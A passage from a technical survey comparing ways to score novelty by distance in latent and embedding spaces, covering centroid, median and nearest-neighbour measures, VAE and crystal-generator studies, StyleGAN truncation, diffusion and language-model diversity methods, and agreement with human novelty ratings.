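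$$d_{\text{med}}(z) = \lVert z - m \rVert, \qquad m = \arg\min_{c} \sum_i \lVert z_i - c \rVert .$$

The median doesn't square the distances, so a few extreme items shift it less than they shift the centroid. Regenwetter and colleagues cite the design researchers Brown and Mueller, who observed that the choice between them can lead to very different results. But the median is still a single centre, so an output between two clusters can score close to 0.

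Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an output is from the closest training item instead of from the centroid. It is very sensitive to individual items, because a single odd training item nearby can make an otherwise unusual output look familiar. Averaging the distances to the $k$ closest items, as novelty search does, reduces this sensitivity. Another version uses only the distance to the $n$-th closest item.

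Distance to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ is a compromise:

$$d_{\text{clus}}(z) = \min_{k} \lVert z - c_k \rVert .$$

With $K=1$ and the mean as the centre, this is centroid distance.

For the four training items from the earlier example, at $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,7)$, the mean is $(2,3)$ but the geometric median is $(2,2)$, because the isolated item at $(2,7)$ pulls the mean upwards. If the items are split into two clusters, the isolated item forms one by itself.

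| Reference | Output A at (2, 4) | Output B at (5, 7) | Copy at (2, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Geometric median | 2.00 | 5.83 | 5.00 |
| Closest item | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Average of the two closest items | 2.24 | 4.19 | 2.55 |
| Closest of two cluster centres | 2.33 | 3.00 | 0 |

B always scores higher than A, by a factor of between 1.3 and 5. The copy scores 0 against the closest training item, but averaging over just two neighbours ranks it above A, which matches nothing in the training set. Averaging therefore protects against odd training items but also makes copies of them harder to detect. The copy scores 0 against the cluster centres only because the copied item has a cluster to itself.

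### Distances between encoded distributions

Applied to a VAE, all the measures above use an item's encoded mean $m(x)$ and discard its spread $s(x)$. *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders* tests whether keeping it helps. One of its scores is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is small when two distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap a lot:

$$D_B(p,q) = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;dz .$$

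The novelty of an item is the smallest $D_B$ between its encoded distribution and that of any normal training item. For the Gaussians that a VAE encoder normally produces, with means $m, m'$ and spreads $s, s'$, the integral works out to

$$D_B = \sum_j \left[ \frac{(m_j-m'_j)^2}{4\,(s_j^2+s_j'^2)} + \frac12 \ln\frac{s_j^2+s_j'^2}{2\,s_j s'_j} \right].$$

A gap between two means therefore adds more to $D_B$ when the encoder gives both items small spreads. If the means differ by 1 in one coordinate, $D_B$ is 0.125 when both spreads are 1 and 12.5 when both are 0.1.

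The study also tests a score that comes close to distance from a centre. This is the penalty from VAE training, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an item's encoded distribution and the standard Gaussian prior:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \lVert m(x) \rVert^2 + \tfrac12\sum_j \left( s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2 \right).$$

Its first term is half the squared distance from the prior's mean.

For the medical test, the researchers trained VAEs on brain scans of healthy volunteers and tried to find multiple sclerosis lesions in three patients. Each item was a single voxel (a small block of the scan) with 46 measurements. The patients contributed more than 5 million voxels, about 55,000 of them in lesions that human raters had marked. For the digit test, the researchers trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tried to detect the tenth, repeating this for every digit. The results below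 are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Digits (mean of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the prior | 0.803 | 0.773 | 0.812 | 0.457 |
| Nearest neighbour, latent means | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.812 |
| Nearest neighbour, Bhattacharyya | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
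| Nearest neighbour, raw measurements | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.884 | not tested |

The three latent scores used the same 16-dimensional network design on the scans and the same 64-dimensional design on the digits, so they can be compared fairly directly. Keeping the spread made almost no difference, but replacing the prior with the nearest neighbour made a large one, especially on the digits, where the centre-like score was worse than chance for six of the ten. When 5 was the unfamiliar digit, the centre-like score had an AUC of 0.144, so a 5 usually scored as less novel than a digit from the training classes. The nearest-neighbour score on the latent means reached 0.876 for the same digit.

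This is probably the best evidence here against measuring from a centre, though it doesn't test centroid distance, because the centre is the prior's mean and the KL score also includes the spreads. If the encoder is less certain about unfamiliar items, their spreads may be closer to the prior's, which would lower the score even when their means are far from the centre. The items are also real data, not generated outputs. The researchers searched for the network with the highest AUC for each score, so the reported AUCs may be somewhat too high.

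With nearest neighbours, the AUC fell to 0.528 for the latent means and 0.480 for the Bhattacharyya distance when 1 was the unfamiliar digit. The study attributes this to strokes in other digits that look like a 1, from which the VAE had learned the shape without being trained on any 1s.

### Crystals under six distance functions

All of these alternatives start from the same description of the items. Changing that description can matter just as much. In *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025) show this for crystal generators. They scored 10,000 crystals from each of seven generators trained on the same dataset of known crystals. They measured novelty as the distance to the closest training crystal, averaged over a generator's outputs, and changed only the distance function.

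Two of the six functions compare composition. One checks whether the chemical formulas match, and the other measures how much one composition must change to become the other, counting swaps between similar elements as small changes. Two others compare structure. The Wyckoff distance is 0 if two crystals share a symmetry group and the same types of atomic site, and 1 otherwise. The average-minimum-distance (AMD) measure is continuous and compares how far atoms are, on average, from their first, second and further neighbours, up to the hundredth. The last two combine composition and structure.

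Which of two pairs of crystals is more alike depends on whether the distance measures composition or structure. Zinc oxide and gallium nitride can crystallise in the same arrangement. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are 0.875 apart in composition (by the continuous measure) but only 0.108 apart in structure (by AMD). Two zinc oxide crystals with different arrangements are 0 apart in composition and 0.510 apart in structure.

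The generators' novelty rankings changed accordingly. Here are three of the seven, with 1 as the most novel:

| Generator | Composition, continuous | Structure, Wyckoff | Structure, AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Chemeleon-DNG | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| ADiT | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Chemeleon-DNG ranks first by one structural measure and last by the other. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) of 0.96 between the two measures of composition, 0.32 between continuous composition and AMD, and −0.36 between the two measures of structure. With only seven generators these values are imprecise, but the negative value is striking because both measures are meant to capture structural novelty. Negishi and colleagues conclude that new symmetry templates are different from new distances between atoms.

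Details of the formulas mattered much less. Changing the number of neighbours in AMD left the rankings nearly the same, and six ways of rescaling the continuous distances mostly did too. But shifting weight between composition and structure in the combined measure did change the rankings.

The most widely used function in the field, a matching routine from the software library pymatgen, has a different weakness. It compares two structures only if their compositions match. Most generated crystals have a composition that isn't in the training data, so they count as novel whatever their structure.

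CDVAE ranks first by five of the six functions, but this is not necessarily a strength. Of its five most novel crystals by the combined continuous measure, one failed a chemical validity check and three others had predicted energies too high for stability.

### Swapping the encoder

Negishi and colleagues avoided learned embeddings because they wanted distances that people could interpret. Research on text usually can't avoid learned embeddings, so its results may depend on which embedding model is used.

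*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) separates the effect of the encoder from that of the distance formula. It uses five encoders and four statistical distances to measure how far each text generator's outputs, taken as a whole, lie from a body of reference text. With the encoder held fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.922 to 0.997 and a mean of 0.970. Changing the encoder substantially changed the rankings of several generators. The paper treats a low distance as desirable and does not measure the novelty of single outputs, but its result suggests that the choice of encoder may matter more than the choice between Euclidean and other distances.

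In creativity research, however, changing the encoder has made little difference to the results. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) re-scores every item in its collection for originality and surprise with encoders from three model families. The overall rankings of 35 language models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 for every pair of encoders. The study also checks one of its main findings, that models with more original word associations do better on its other measures, by scoring the associations with one encoder and the other measures with another. The average correlation between tasks stayed between 0.41 and 0.48 for all nine combinations, so the finding doesn't depend on both scores coming from the same space. *One Model, Many Modes*, which measures distance from a base model's responses, also reaches the same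 conclusions with each of three encoders.

The choice of encoders may explain the disagreement. The creativity study uses three encoders, all built to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* uses two such encoders and three general language models, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, whose internal vectors may reflect style and grammar more strongly.

The high correlations are also between averages over many outputs, which can agree even when the scores of individual outputs don't. Suppose 35 models differ in true originality with a standard deviation of 0.3, outputs from the same model vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and two encoders' scores correlate at only 0.5 on that variation. The scores then correlate at about 0.54 across individual outputs, but at about 0.99 across model averages if each model contributes 400 outputs. Changing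 the encoder can therefore leave a leaderboard of models nearly unchanged while changing which ten outputs are rated most novel.

Retraining the same encoder also changes the embedding. Syrota and colleagues found that Euclidean latent distances varied considerably between retrained copies of a model, but they did not report whether items kept their rank. Testing this for centroid distance would require scoring one fixed set of outputs with many retrained encoders and comparing each output's rank across them.

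### When training shrinks the latent space

Training can also be designed to arrange the latent space around centres, which ought to make distance from them more informative. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz (2026), in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection*, found that it can do the opposite. Their VAE learns to recognise normal computer activity in a sequence of tasks and flags possible attacks. It has a four-dimensional latent space and eight centres $c_k$ that move during training. One added penalty pulls each of the $N$ items in a training batch toward its closest centre,

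$$L_{\text{attract}} = \frac1N \sum_i \min_k \lVert m(x_i) - c_k \rVert^2 ,$$

and another pushes centres apart if they are less than 3 units from each other. At test time, an item's score is its distance to the closest centre, the $d_{\text{clus}}$ defined above.

Between 98% and 100% of the points from every task went to a single centre, leaving the other seven almost empty. The hope was that different kinds of activity would settle around different centres, but the penalties do not discourage them from sharing one. They only require each item to be close to some centre and the centres to be far from one another.

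Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz measured the shrinkage by dividing the typical distance of points from their middle in an ordinary VAE by their typical distance from the closest centre in the modified one. They then used the modified VAE to score items in two ways, by distance to the closest centre and by reconstruction error, which is the difference between an item and the decoder's output for it. The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve (higher is better), averaged over three random seeds.

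| Dataset | Shrinkage factor | Ordinary VAE, reconstruction | Modified VAE, reconstruction | Modified VAE, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFA-LD (system calls) | 461–606 | 0.1507 | 0.1865 | 0.1594 |
| NSL-KDD (network connections) | 28–50 | 0.8715 | 0.8644 | 0.7798 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network connections) | 3.8–10.5 | 0.9439 | 0.9325 | 0.9501 |

The last two columns use the same training and differ only in scoring. Distance did worse than reconstruction error on every seed for the first two datasets. It did better on the third, where the latent space shrank least. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz's explanation is that distance carries almost no signal once the points have collapsed, whereas reconstruction error still measures how far the output is from the original item.

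That explanation is plausible but somewhat too strong. Dividing every distance by 600 would leave the ranking unchanged, so the shrinkage factor doesn't by itself measure lost information. The ranking is useful if unusual items are still further out than ordinary ones. On ADFA-LD, where the shrinkage was greatest, distance still scored slightly above the ordinary VAE on average, although a separate run of the same configuration put it slightly below. The shrinkage measurements also come from only one seed per dataset.

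The two ADFA-LD runs used the same nominal settings and the same three seeds, yet for one seed the distance score achieved 0.1687 in one run and 0.1350 in the other. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz suspect that the results differed because the graphics processor scheduled its calculations in a different order.

They also found a problem unrelated to the centres. In NSL-KDD, 16 of 1,600 test points had latent vectors up to a million times longer than the rest, in both the ordinary and the modified VAE. The cause was four input columns that were 0 for almost every training item. Rescaling these columns by their range in the training data meant dividing by a number close to zero, so a rare non-zero value became enormous. By centroid distance, these connections would be by far the most novel in the dataset, purely because of the rescaling. Even one of them among 1,600 reference items could move the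 mean by hundreds of times the typical length of a latent vector, while the geometric median would barely move.

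## Experiments that move generators away from the centre

To see how distance affects an output, researchers have to change how far a generator's latent vectors lie from the centre and examine the results. Scoring a fixed set of items can't show this effect. Researchers have made such changes in image generators since at least 2018, but they usually move outputs toward the centre because the images look better there.

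### Truncation in StyleGAN

The usual way to do this is truncation, and its best-known form belongs to StyleGAN, a GAN that Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). StyleGAN draws a random vector $z$ of 512 numbers, and a small network converts it into a second vector $w$ of the same length, which controls the image. Truncation replaces $w$ with

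$$w' = w_{\text{mean}} + \psi\,(w - w_{\text{mean}}),$$

where $w_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of $w$ over many random draws. Subtracting $w_{\text{mean}}$ from both sides shows that $w'$ lies exactly $\psi$ times as far from the centre as $w$ did.

Suppose the centre is at $(2,3)$ and $w$ is at $(5,7)$, a distance of 5. With $\psi = 0.7$, $w'$ is at $(4.1, 5.8)$ and the distance is 3.5. With $\psi = 0.5$, the distance is 2.5. At $\psi = 0$, every $w'$ is at the centre, and the generator produces only slight variations of one image. Karras and colleagues used $\psi = 0.7$ for their sample faces, but only in the low-resolution layers, so that fine details kept their full variation.

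StyleGAN has no encoder, so the centre here is the mean of the generator's own latent vectors rather than the training centroid. This centre usually decodes to a good image, whereas diffusion models fail at the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian. StyleGAN's $w$ vectors don't have to follow a Gaussian, because the small network that produces them can arrange them however suits the rest of the generator.

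*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) measures the effect of $\psi$ by comparing generated and real images in a separate model's embedding space. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region of the generated ones. At $\psi = 0$, StyleGAN had high precision and zero recall. As $\psi$ increased, precision fell and recall rose. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) repeats the experiment with StyleGAN2 and gets much the same curves, with a slight difference for one embedding.

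The loss of variety can be large. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) measures it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images, as a group, are more like the real ones. For StyleGAN2, FID was about 37 without truncation and about 81 at $\psi = 0.5$. In the same study, a classifier trained to detect truncated images from one generator could also detect truncated images from another generator trained independently. Without truncation, the classifier needed examples from several generators to detect images from a new one. This suggests that separately trained generators resemble each other most near their centres. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that stronger truncation in a text-to-image GAN made images match their prompts better but worsened FID.

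Precision counts any image outside the region of real images as a loss, whether it shows an unusual but convincing face or a face with a distorted ear, so it can't show that outputs gain novelty and lose realism as they move outward. These experiments also kept $\psi$ between 0 and 1, so they cover only the range between the centre and ordinary outputs.

Some of the lost realism may have little to do with novelty. *Feature Proliferation* (2023) describes a method for correcting artifacts in StyleGAN images that keeps more variety than truncation at the same precision. If a repair can remove a flaw and keep more of the variety, the flaw probably wasn't what made the image unusual.

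Using a single centre also causes problems here. The generator in *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) generates paintings in a requested category, such as flower paintings. As images moved toward the global centre, they gradually lost the requested category, so they became less typical flower paintings even though their centroid distance shrank. The proposed remedy gives each category its own centre.

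### A score based on latent density

Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, score a latent vector by how densely the training vectors surround it:

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training vector close to $z$ contributes nearly 1 to the sum and a distant one nearly 0, with $\sigma$ setting what counts as close.

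This is not centroid distance, but it approaches it as $\sigma$ grows. When $\sigma$ is much larger than all the distances involved, the approximation $e^{-t} \approx 1 - t$ and the variance identity give

$$D(z) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 + V}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $V$ is the training variance. Ranking by density is then the same as ranking by closeness to the centroid. With a very small $\sigma$, only the nearest training items matter. Xu and colleagues used $\sigma = 20$ in their main experiments, and how close this comes to the centroid limit depends on the scale of each model's latent vectors. They did find that their highest-scoring images of animals were less varied with a large $\sigma$ than with a small one.

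They tested VAEs, GANs and latent diffusion models, extracting 60,000 reference vectors for each and scoring 20,000 random ones. For StyleGAN models, the reference vectors were also random draws of $w$, so the score measured density among the generator's own latents. Clean images scored high, while blurred or distorted ones scored low. For example, high-scoring dog faces were clear and frontal, while low-scoring ones were badly distorted. The score fell as $\psi$ increased. It also fell, and artifacts appeared, when they moved a face's latent vector along the direction that changes pose.

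Two of the checks did not depend on the latent space. When 12 people had to choose the more realistic of two sets of nine images, 11 answers favoured the set with the higher score. In the other check, a classifier had to recognise new classes of object from one or five generated images per class. These are its accuracies in percent on two benchmarks:

| Images used as examples | miniImageNet, 1 image | miniImageNet, 5 images | tieredImageNet, 1 image | tieredImageNet, 5 images |
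|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest density | 63.43 | 71.97 | 64.62 | 75.08 |
| Random | 63.87 | 72.76 | 66.04 | 77.10 |
| Highest density | 67.15 | 73.60 | 68.39 | 77.42 |

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of better image quality, but the test doesn't separate quality from typicality. A typical picture of a dog is a more useful single example than an odd one, even if both are flawless. On miniImageNet with one image, the lowest-density examples did nearly as well as random ones, which would be surprising if sparse regions produced mostly broken images.

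A generator of microscope images of breast tissue gave the clearest exception. Its high-density images showed representative cells, while its low-density images were mostly blank. The blank images were not degraded, so the decoder had not failed, but a person would not call them creative either. Xu and colleagues suggest that such images are rare in the training data but easy to produce because their layout is so simple.

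### Aiming for improbable images

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) aimed to generate rare images that still look real. Ordinary sampling mostly returns images from dense regions, so they added two guidance terms to the denoising process. One steers the image toward sparse regions of a separate classifier's embedding space. The other uses a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and steers the image toward what that network classifies as real. Without the second term, the first could produce unrealistic images. They also compared the results with training images and concluded that the model was not simply reproducing memorised rare examples.

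Later work looked for rarity measures that rely less on a separate classifier. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to estimate the original, and measures how much the image has changed. Rare images tend to change more because the model restores them toward common ones.

Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, define improbability relative to what a generator would normally make for a given prompt. They use the text-to-image model Kandinsky 2.1, which first turns a prompt into an image embedding and then decodes the embedding into a picture. The embeddings belong to CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a common space. Their method works as follows:

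1. For a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", Kandinsky produces 5,000 image embeddings. The method compresses each from 768 numbers to 50, which preserves over 95% of the variance, and fits a Gaussian to them.
2. An optimiser adjusts the vector for the word "vehicle", or a small set of weights added to the model, so that new embeddings become less probable under this Gaussian.
3. Whenever an embedding becomes too dissimilar to that of the prompt, the optimiser stops pursuing improbability until it has pulled the embedding back.
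4. Every 25 steps, a language model that can process images judges whether the decoded picture still shows a vehicle. If not, the run ends.

Making embeddings less probable under a Gaussian means increasing their Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's mean. Here, that mean is the average of 5,000 generated embeddings for one prompt, not the training centroid.

Song and Elgammal compared their images with those of ConceptLab, an earlier method that looks for new members of a category by excluding known subcategories. For each of the eight subjects tested, most participants found the new images more creative, including 75% for vehicles and 70.8% for aliens. The study asked participants only which images were more creative, so the results don't measure quality separately.

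The experiments also show how easily a generator can produce improbable images. One run on handbags initially lowered the probability by changing the background. When the optimiser could adjust only an adjective in the prompt, it tended to settle on vivid colours. Without the language model's check, images of "fruit" turned into human figures decorated with small fruit motifs, which kept the embedding close to the prompt. Song and Elgammal therefore let users mark a group of unappealing results, and the optimiser then avoids that region as well.

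### Spreading a generator's outputs more widely

Farnia, Goli and Gohari (2026), in *Imaginative Generative AI*, do without a centre and control how widely the outputs spread as a group. They scale every embedding $\phi(x)$ to length one and average the matrices $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}$ over the outputs. The eigenvalues $p_i$ of this average add up to 1 and give the share of the outputs' variation (measured from the origin) in each of several perpendicular directions. The measure of spread is their entropy,

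$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

The quantity $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of directions. It is 2 if the outputs use two directions equally, and about 1.4 if the two shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

The method first generates 2,048 ordinary outputs to find which directions the model underuses. Then, at each denoising step, it predicts the finished image and nudges it toward those directions, with a multiplier $\lambda$ setting the strength. Raising $\lambda$ should restore variety that the generator lost in training until the outputs reach the entropy of the real data, which Farnia and colleagues call the "entropy wall". Past that point, the outputs are more spread out than the data and must depart from it.

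The results below are for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two distances compare generated images with real ones in different embedding spaces, and a lower distance means the generated images are more like the real ones.

| $\lambda$ | Entropy $H$ | Recall | Distance, Inception (FID) | Distance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 2.040 | 0.598 | 9.00 | 118.3 |
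| 0.36 | 2.141 | 0.636 | 7.51 | 114.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.349 | 0.696 | 5.92 | 123.0 |
| 2 | 2.498 | 0.727 | 6.37 | 143.5 |
| 3 | 2.633 | 0.760 | 8.13 | 170.7 |

At first, both distances fall while recall rises, which supports the claim of repair. But where repair turns into extrapolation depends on the embedding. Of the settings in the table, $\lambda = 0.36$ gives the smallest distance to the data under DINOv2, and $\lambda = 1.2$ under Inception. At $\lambda = 3$, the outputs are still closer to the data than the original model's under one embedding, but 44% further away under the other.

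The Inception check uses a different model from DINOv2, which steers the method. But it still measures resemblance to the training data, so outside the range of that data, both a successful invention and a ruined picture could make the score worse. Farnia and colleagues warn against reading the increase as a decline in visual quality. For text-to-image models, they show examples, such as skyscrapers with curved shells and split tops, but don't report ratings.

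According to their theory, the method can go "beyond the data" only by making the original model's rare outputs more common. The ideal version multiplies the probability of each output by a bounded factor, so an output that the original model could never produce remains impossible. The practical version only approximates this, so the limit may not hold exactly.

### Separate conditions for novelty and reliability

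*An Information Theoretic Framework for Graph Novelty Generation via Latent Mixture Modeling* (June 2026) presents a method that encodes every node of a network as a latent vector, models the network's communities as clusters, and proposes a group of new nodes. The method then compares description lengths, the amount of information needed to record a set of vectors with the best-fitting model of a given kind. It uses neither centroid distance nor density alone.

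For a proposed group $s$ and an existing cluster $c_k$, the novelty condition is

$$L(c_k \cup s) - L(c_k) - L(s) > \epsilon_1 N_k ,$$

where $L$ is description length and $N_k$ is the number of vectors in the two sets together. If describing them jointly costs much more than describing them separately, they probably follow different distributions. The group must pass this test against every cluster. The reliability condition makes a similar comparison for the network as a whole, with $s$ as an extra cluster, but sets an upper limit on the additional cost.

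The method generates candidates by mixing the existing clusters' mean directions and adding a little noise, so the candidates fall between those clusters. A new community can therefore be novel without being further from the centroid than the old ones, and centroid distance might well score it as ordinary.

In a test with 210 nodes in seven communities, the method generated 500 groups of 30 nodes. The novelty score had a rank correlation of 0.967 with how improbable the new nodes' links were under a model of the original network. Keeping only the quarter of groups with the best reliability scores raised average connectedness to the rest of the network from 0.18 to 0.37. This measure of quality uses the decoded network, but it is not entirely independent of the latent space, because the decoder links two nodes according to the dot product of their latent vectors. On two real networks, one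 of products and one of physicists, stricter reliability thresholds still improved the structure, but stricter novelty thresholds did not always produce more novel structures.

The paper also proves that, with a high enough threshold, the probability of mistaking a sample from an existing cluster for a novel one shrinks exponentially as the sets grow. It gives a similar guarantee for reliability, but none that a sample will satisfy both conditions at once. The experiments used only six or eight latent dimensions because acceptable samples become very rare in high dimensions.

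### Latent conditioning of language models

Language models have no single latent vector for a whole text, but it is possible to give them one as an extra input. Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a model asked for a poem will write a coherent poem about pancakes if its prompt also includes a pancake recipe. They replace the recipe with a random vector. An encoder turns the prompt into an embedding $e$, and the method draws

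$$z = e + \sigma\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

A small trained network, the projector, converts $z$ into a form that the language model can process like a word. The model writes a response, and a second call rewrites it to fit the original request. Another version picks a point on the line through the embeddings of two earlier responses, six to ten times as far from the first embedding as the second is.

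Bystroński and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's responses to the same prompt are meaningfully different. Its utility score adds up the quality of only the responses that differ from all earlier ones. The table shows results for 30 responses. G2 is an existing method for making a model's responses more varied.

| Method | Distinct responses | Utility |
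|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.79 | 0.79 |
| G2 | 13.60 | 4.33 |
| Random vectors | 16.50 | 3.73 |
| G2 for the first 20%, then random vectors | 17.77 | 4.66 |

Random vectors alone produced more variety than G2 but less utility, and combining the two did best on both. Utility increases with variety as well as quality, so it can't show whether the average response got better or worse.

They also measured originality with the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. An automated scorer, designed to agree with human raters, gave the method's best idea an average of 4.99 out of 5, compared with 4.93 for G2 and 4.58 for a discussion between several language models. The difference between the first two figures means little, because both are the best of 500 attempts and almost at the top of the scale. The test had no separate score for whether the ideas would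 work.

An earlier prototype, described in *Large Language Models as Innovators* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025), had much smaller effects. It sampled only near the midpoint between two existing ideas and improved originality by 0.001 to 0.012 on four tests. GPT-4o selected the ideas for relevance and originality and also scored the final results, so the gains may partly reflect this selection.

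One experiment in the 2026 study conditioned each new response on the centroid (mean embedding) of the earlier ones. With this method, 15 responses contained 4.19 distinct answers, compared with 4.20 when conditioning on a single earlier response and 10.67 with random vectors. The centroid was thus no more limiting than a single earlier response, and the gain with random vectors came from varying the vector.

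### Novelty, decoder failure, or no effect

Moving a latent vector away from the centre can make the output more novel, but it can also give the decoder a vector unlike those it was trained to decode. In chemistry, for example, the decoder may then produce an impossible molecule. A distance or density score can't distinguish novel outputs from these failures.

Song and Elgammal switched off the safeguards in steps 3 and 4, optimised images of aliens with five random seeds, and had people rate the results for creativity. The original image had a fixed score of 1, and 0 meant that the picture no longer belonged to the category. Ratings typically climbed to about 3 or 4 and then fell to 0 as the optimisation continued. Moving outward therefore seemed to increase creativity for a while, but the embeddings continued to become less probable after the images had stopped showing aliens.

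The pictures quickly degraded when the optimiser reached an improbable embedding by changing the image embedding directly, but they stayed coherent when it pursued the same objective by adjusting the word or the added weights. A plausible reason is that direct changes can produce embeddings that the first stage of the model would never pass to the decoder. If so, the damage comes from unfamiliar combinations of coordinates and not from distance alone.

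Farnia and colleagues compared their method with random noise. They took a model of artificial data in separate clusters and added Gaussian noise to its outputs until the entropy matched that of their method. The noise blurred every cluster into a diffuse cloud, whereas their method kept the clusters and filled the gaps between them. Outputs with the same entropy can be very different, and only those from their method had a structure that noise doesn't explain.

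Distance can also have almost no effect. Bystroński and colleagues varied $\sigma$ while generating 15 responses per prompt, with G2 providing the first 30%:

| $\sigma$ | Distinct responses | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.75 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 10.57 | 4.76 |
| 4.77 | 10.67 | 4.77 |
| 500 | 10.76 | 4.75 |
| 10,000 | 10.75 | 4.71 |

The first increase in $\sigma$ produced more variety. After that, moving the vectors 20,000 times further from the prompt's embedding had little effect on variety or utility. Bystroński and colleagues suggest that the system may normalise the length of the vectors, or that the projector may map unfamiliar inputs back to a region that the language model can handle. In either case, a novelty score based on distance in this space would be far higher for the last set of responses than for the second, although the two sets contain nearly the same number of distinct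 answers.

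## Comparisons with human judgements of novelty

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* provides the most direct test of whether people find distant outputs more novel. It compares human ratings with four distances, one of which is measured from the centroid of an agent's earlier attempts, not of training data.

### Four distances and one set of ratings

The agents are language models that plan, write and run code for past machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. An episode begins when the agent proposes a new plan and ends when its code runs and earns a valid score. Three annotators (two master's students and an undergraduate) rated how much each of 300 episodes departed from earlier episodes in the same run, from 0 for repeating an earlier approach to 4 for reframing the whole problem. A majority vote normally decided the label. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.724,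 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

A separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, turned each episode's plan and code into an embedding $v_i$. Writing $\mathrm{sim}$ for cosine similarity and numbering episodes from 0, three of the scores are

$$d_{\text{near}} = 1-\max_{j<i}\,\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j), \qquad d_{\text{cent}} = 1-\mathrm{sim}(v_i,c_i), \qquad d_{\text{mean}} = \frac1i\sum_{j<i}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)\bigr),$$

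where $c_i = \frac1i\sum_{j<i} v_j$ is the centroid of the earlier episodes. The graph-based score links episodes whose similarity exceeds 0.4. It is the cost of inserting the new episode into this graph, which rises with the number of links. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the human ratings, along with that of GPT-5, which rated the same episodes on the same scale.

| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
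|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 | 0.675 to 0.781 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.637 | 0.565 to 0.700 |
| Centroid | 0.589 | 0.510 to 0.659 |
| Mean | 0.503 | 0.413 to 0.583 |
| Graph | −0.329 | −0.426 to −0.224 |

Centroid distance tracks perceived novelty here. If the scores were bell-shaped and had no ties, a correlation of 0.589 would mean that centroid distance orders a random pair of episodes the same way as the annotators about 70% of the time. Nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better, but the intervals overlap, so it isn't certain which of the two is better. The graph score is negative because episodes with many links are familiar, and it would still be the weakest of the four if its sign were reversed.

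The gap between the centroid and the mean is odd at first sight. If all embeddings have length one, as is usual, then

$$1-d_{\text{mean}} = \lVert c_i\rVert\,(1-d_{\text{cent}}),$$

so for any one history the two scores put all possible next episodes in the same order. They can disagree only about episodes with different histories, which the 300 ratings include. The length $\lVert c_i\rVert$ is close to 1 when the earlier attempts were alike and smaller when they varied. Mean distance is never below $1-\lVert c_i\rVert$, so after a varied history even the most ordinary next step gets a high score.

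For example, suppose an agent has tried two approaches whose embeddings are at right angles, and then repeats one of them exactly. A repeat is a 0 on the annotators' scale. The nearest-neighbour score is also 0, but the centroid score is 0.29 and the mean score is 0.50.

Some of the nearest-neighbour score's lead may come from the design of the test. The scale rates whether an episode repeats any earlier approach, which is close to what nearest-neighbour distance measures. A longer history can also lower an episode's distance to its nearest neighbour but never raise it, and GPT-5's novelty ratings fell as runs went on, so part of the correlation may reflect position in the run. The test conditions were also easy for the centroid. Runs had at most ten episodes, so it averaged at most nine vectors, and in the second episode of a run all three formulas give the same number. A training centroid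 averages thousands or millions of items and may do worse.

Novelty was only weakly correlated with success. The study rescales each episode's competition score so that a sample submission gets 0 and the best human entry gets 1, then correlates the change in this score between consecutive episodes with the change in novelty, as rated by GPT-5. The correlation was between −0.026 and 0.056 for three agent configurations, and −0.111 for human competitors.

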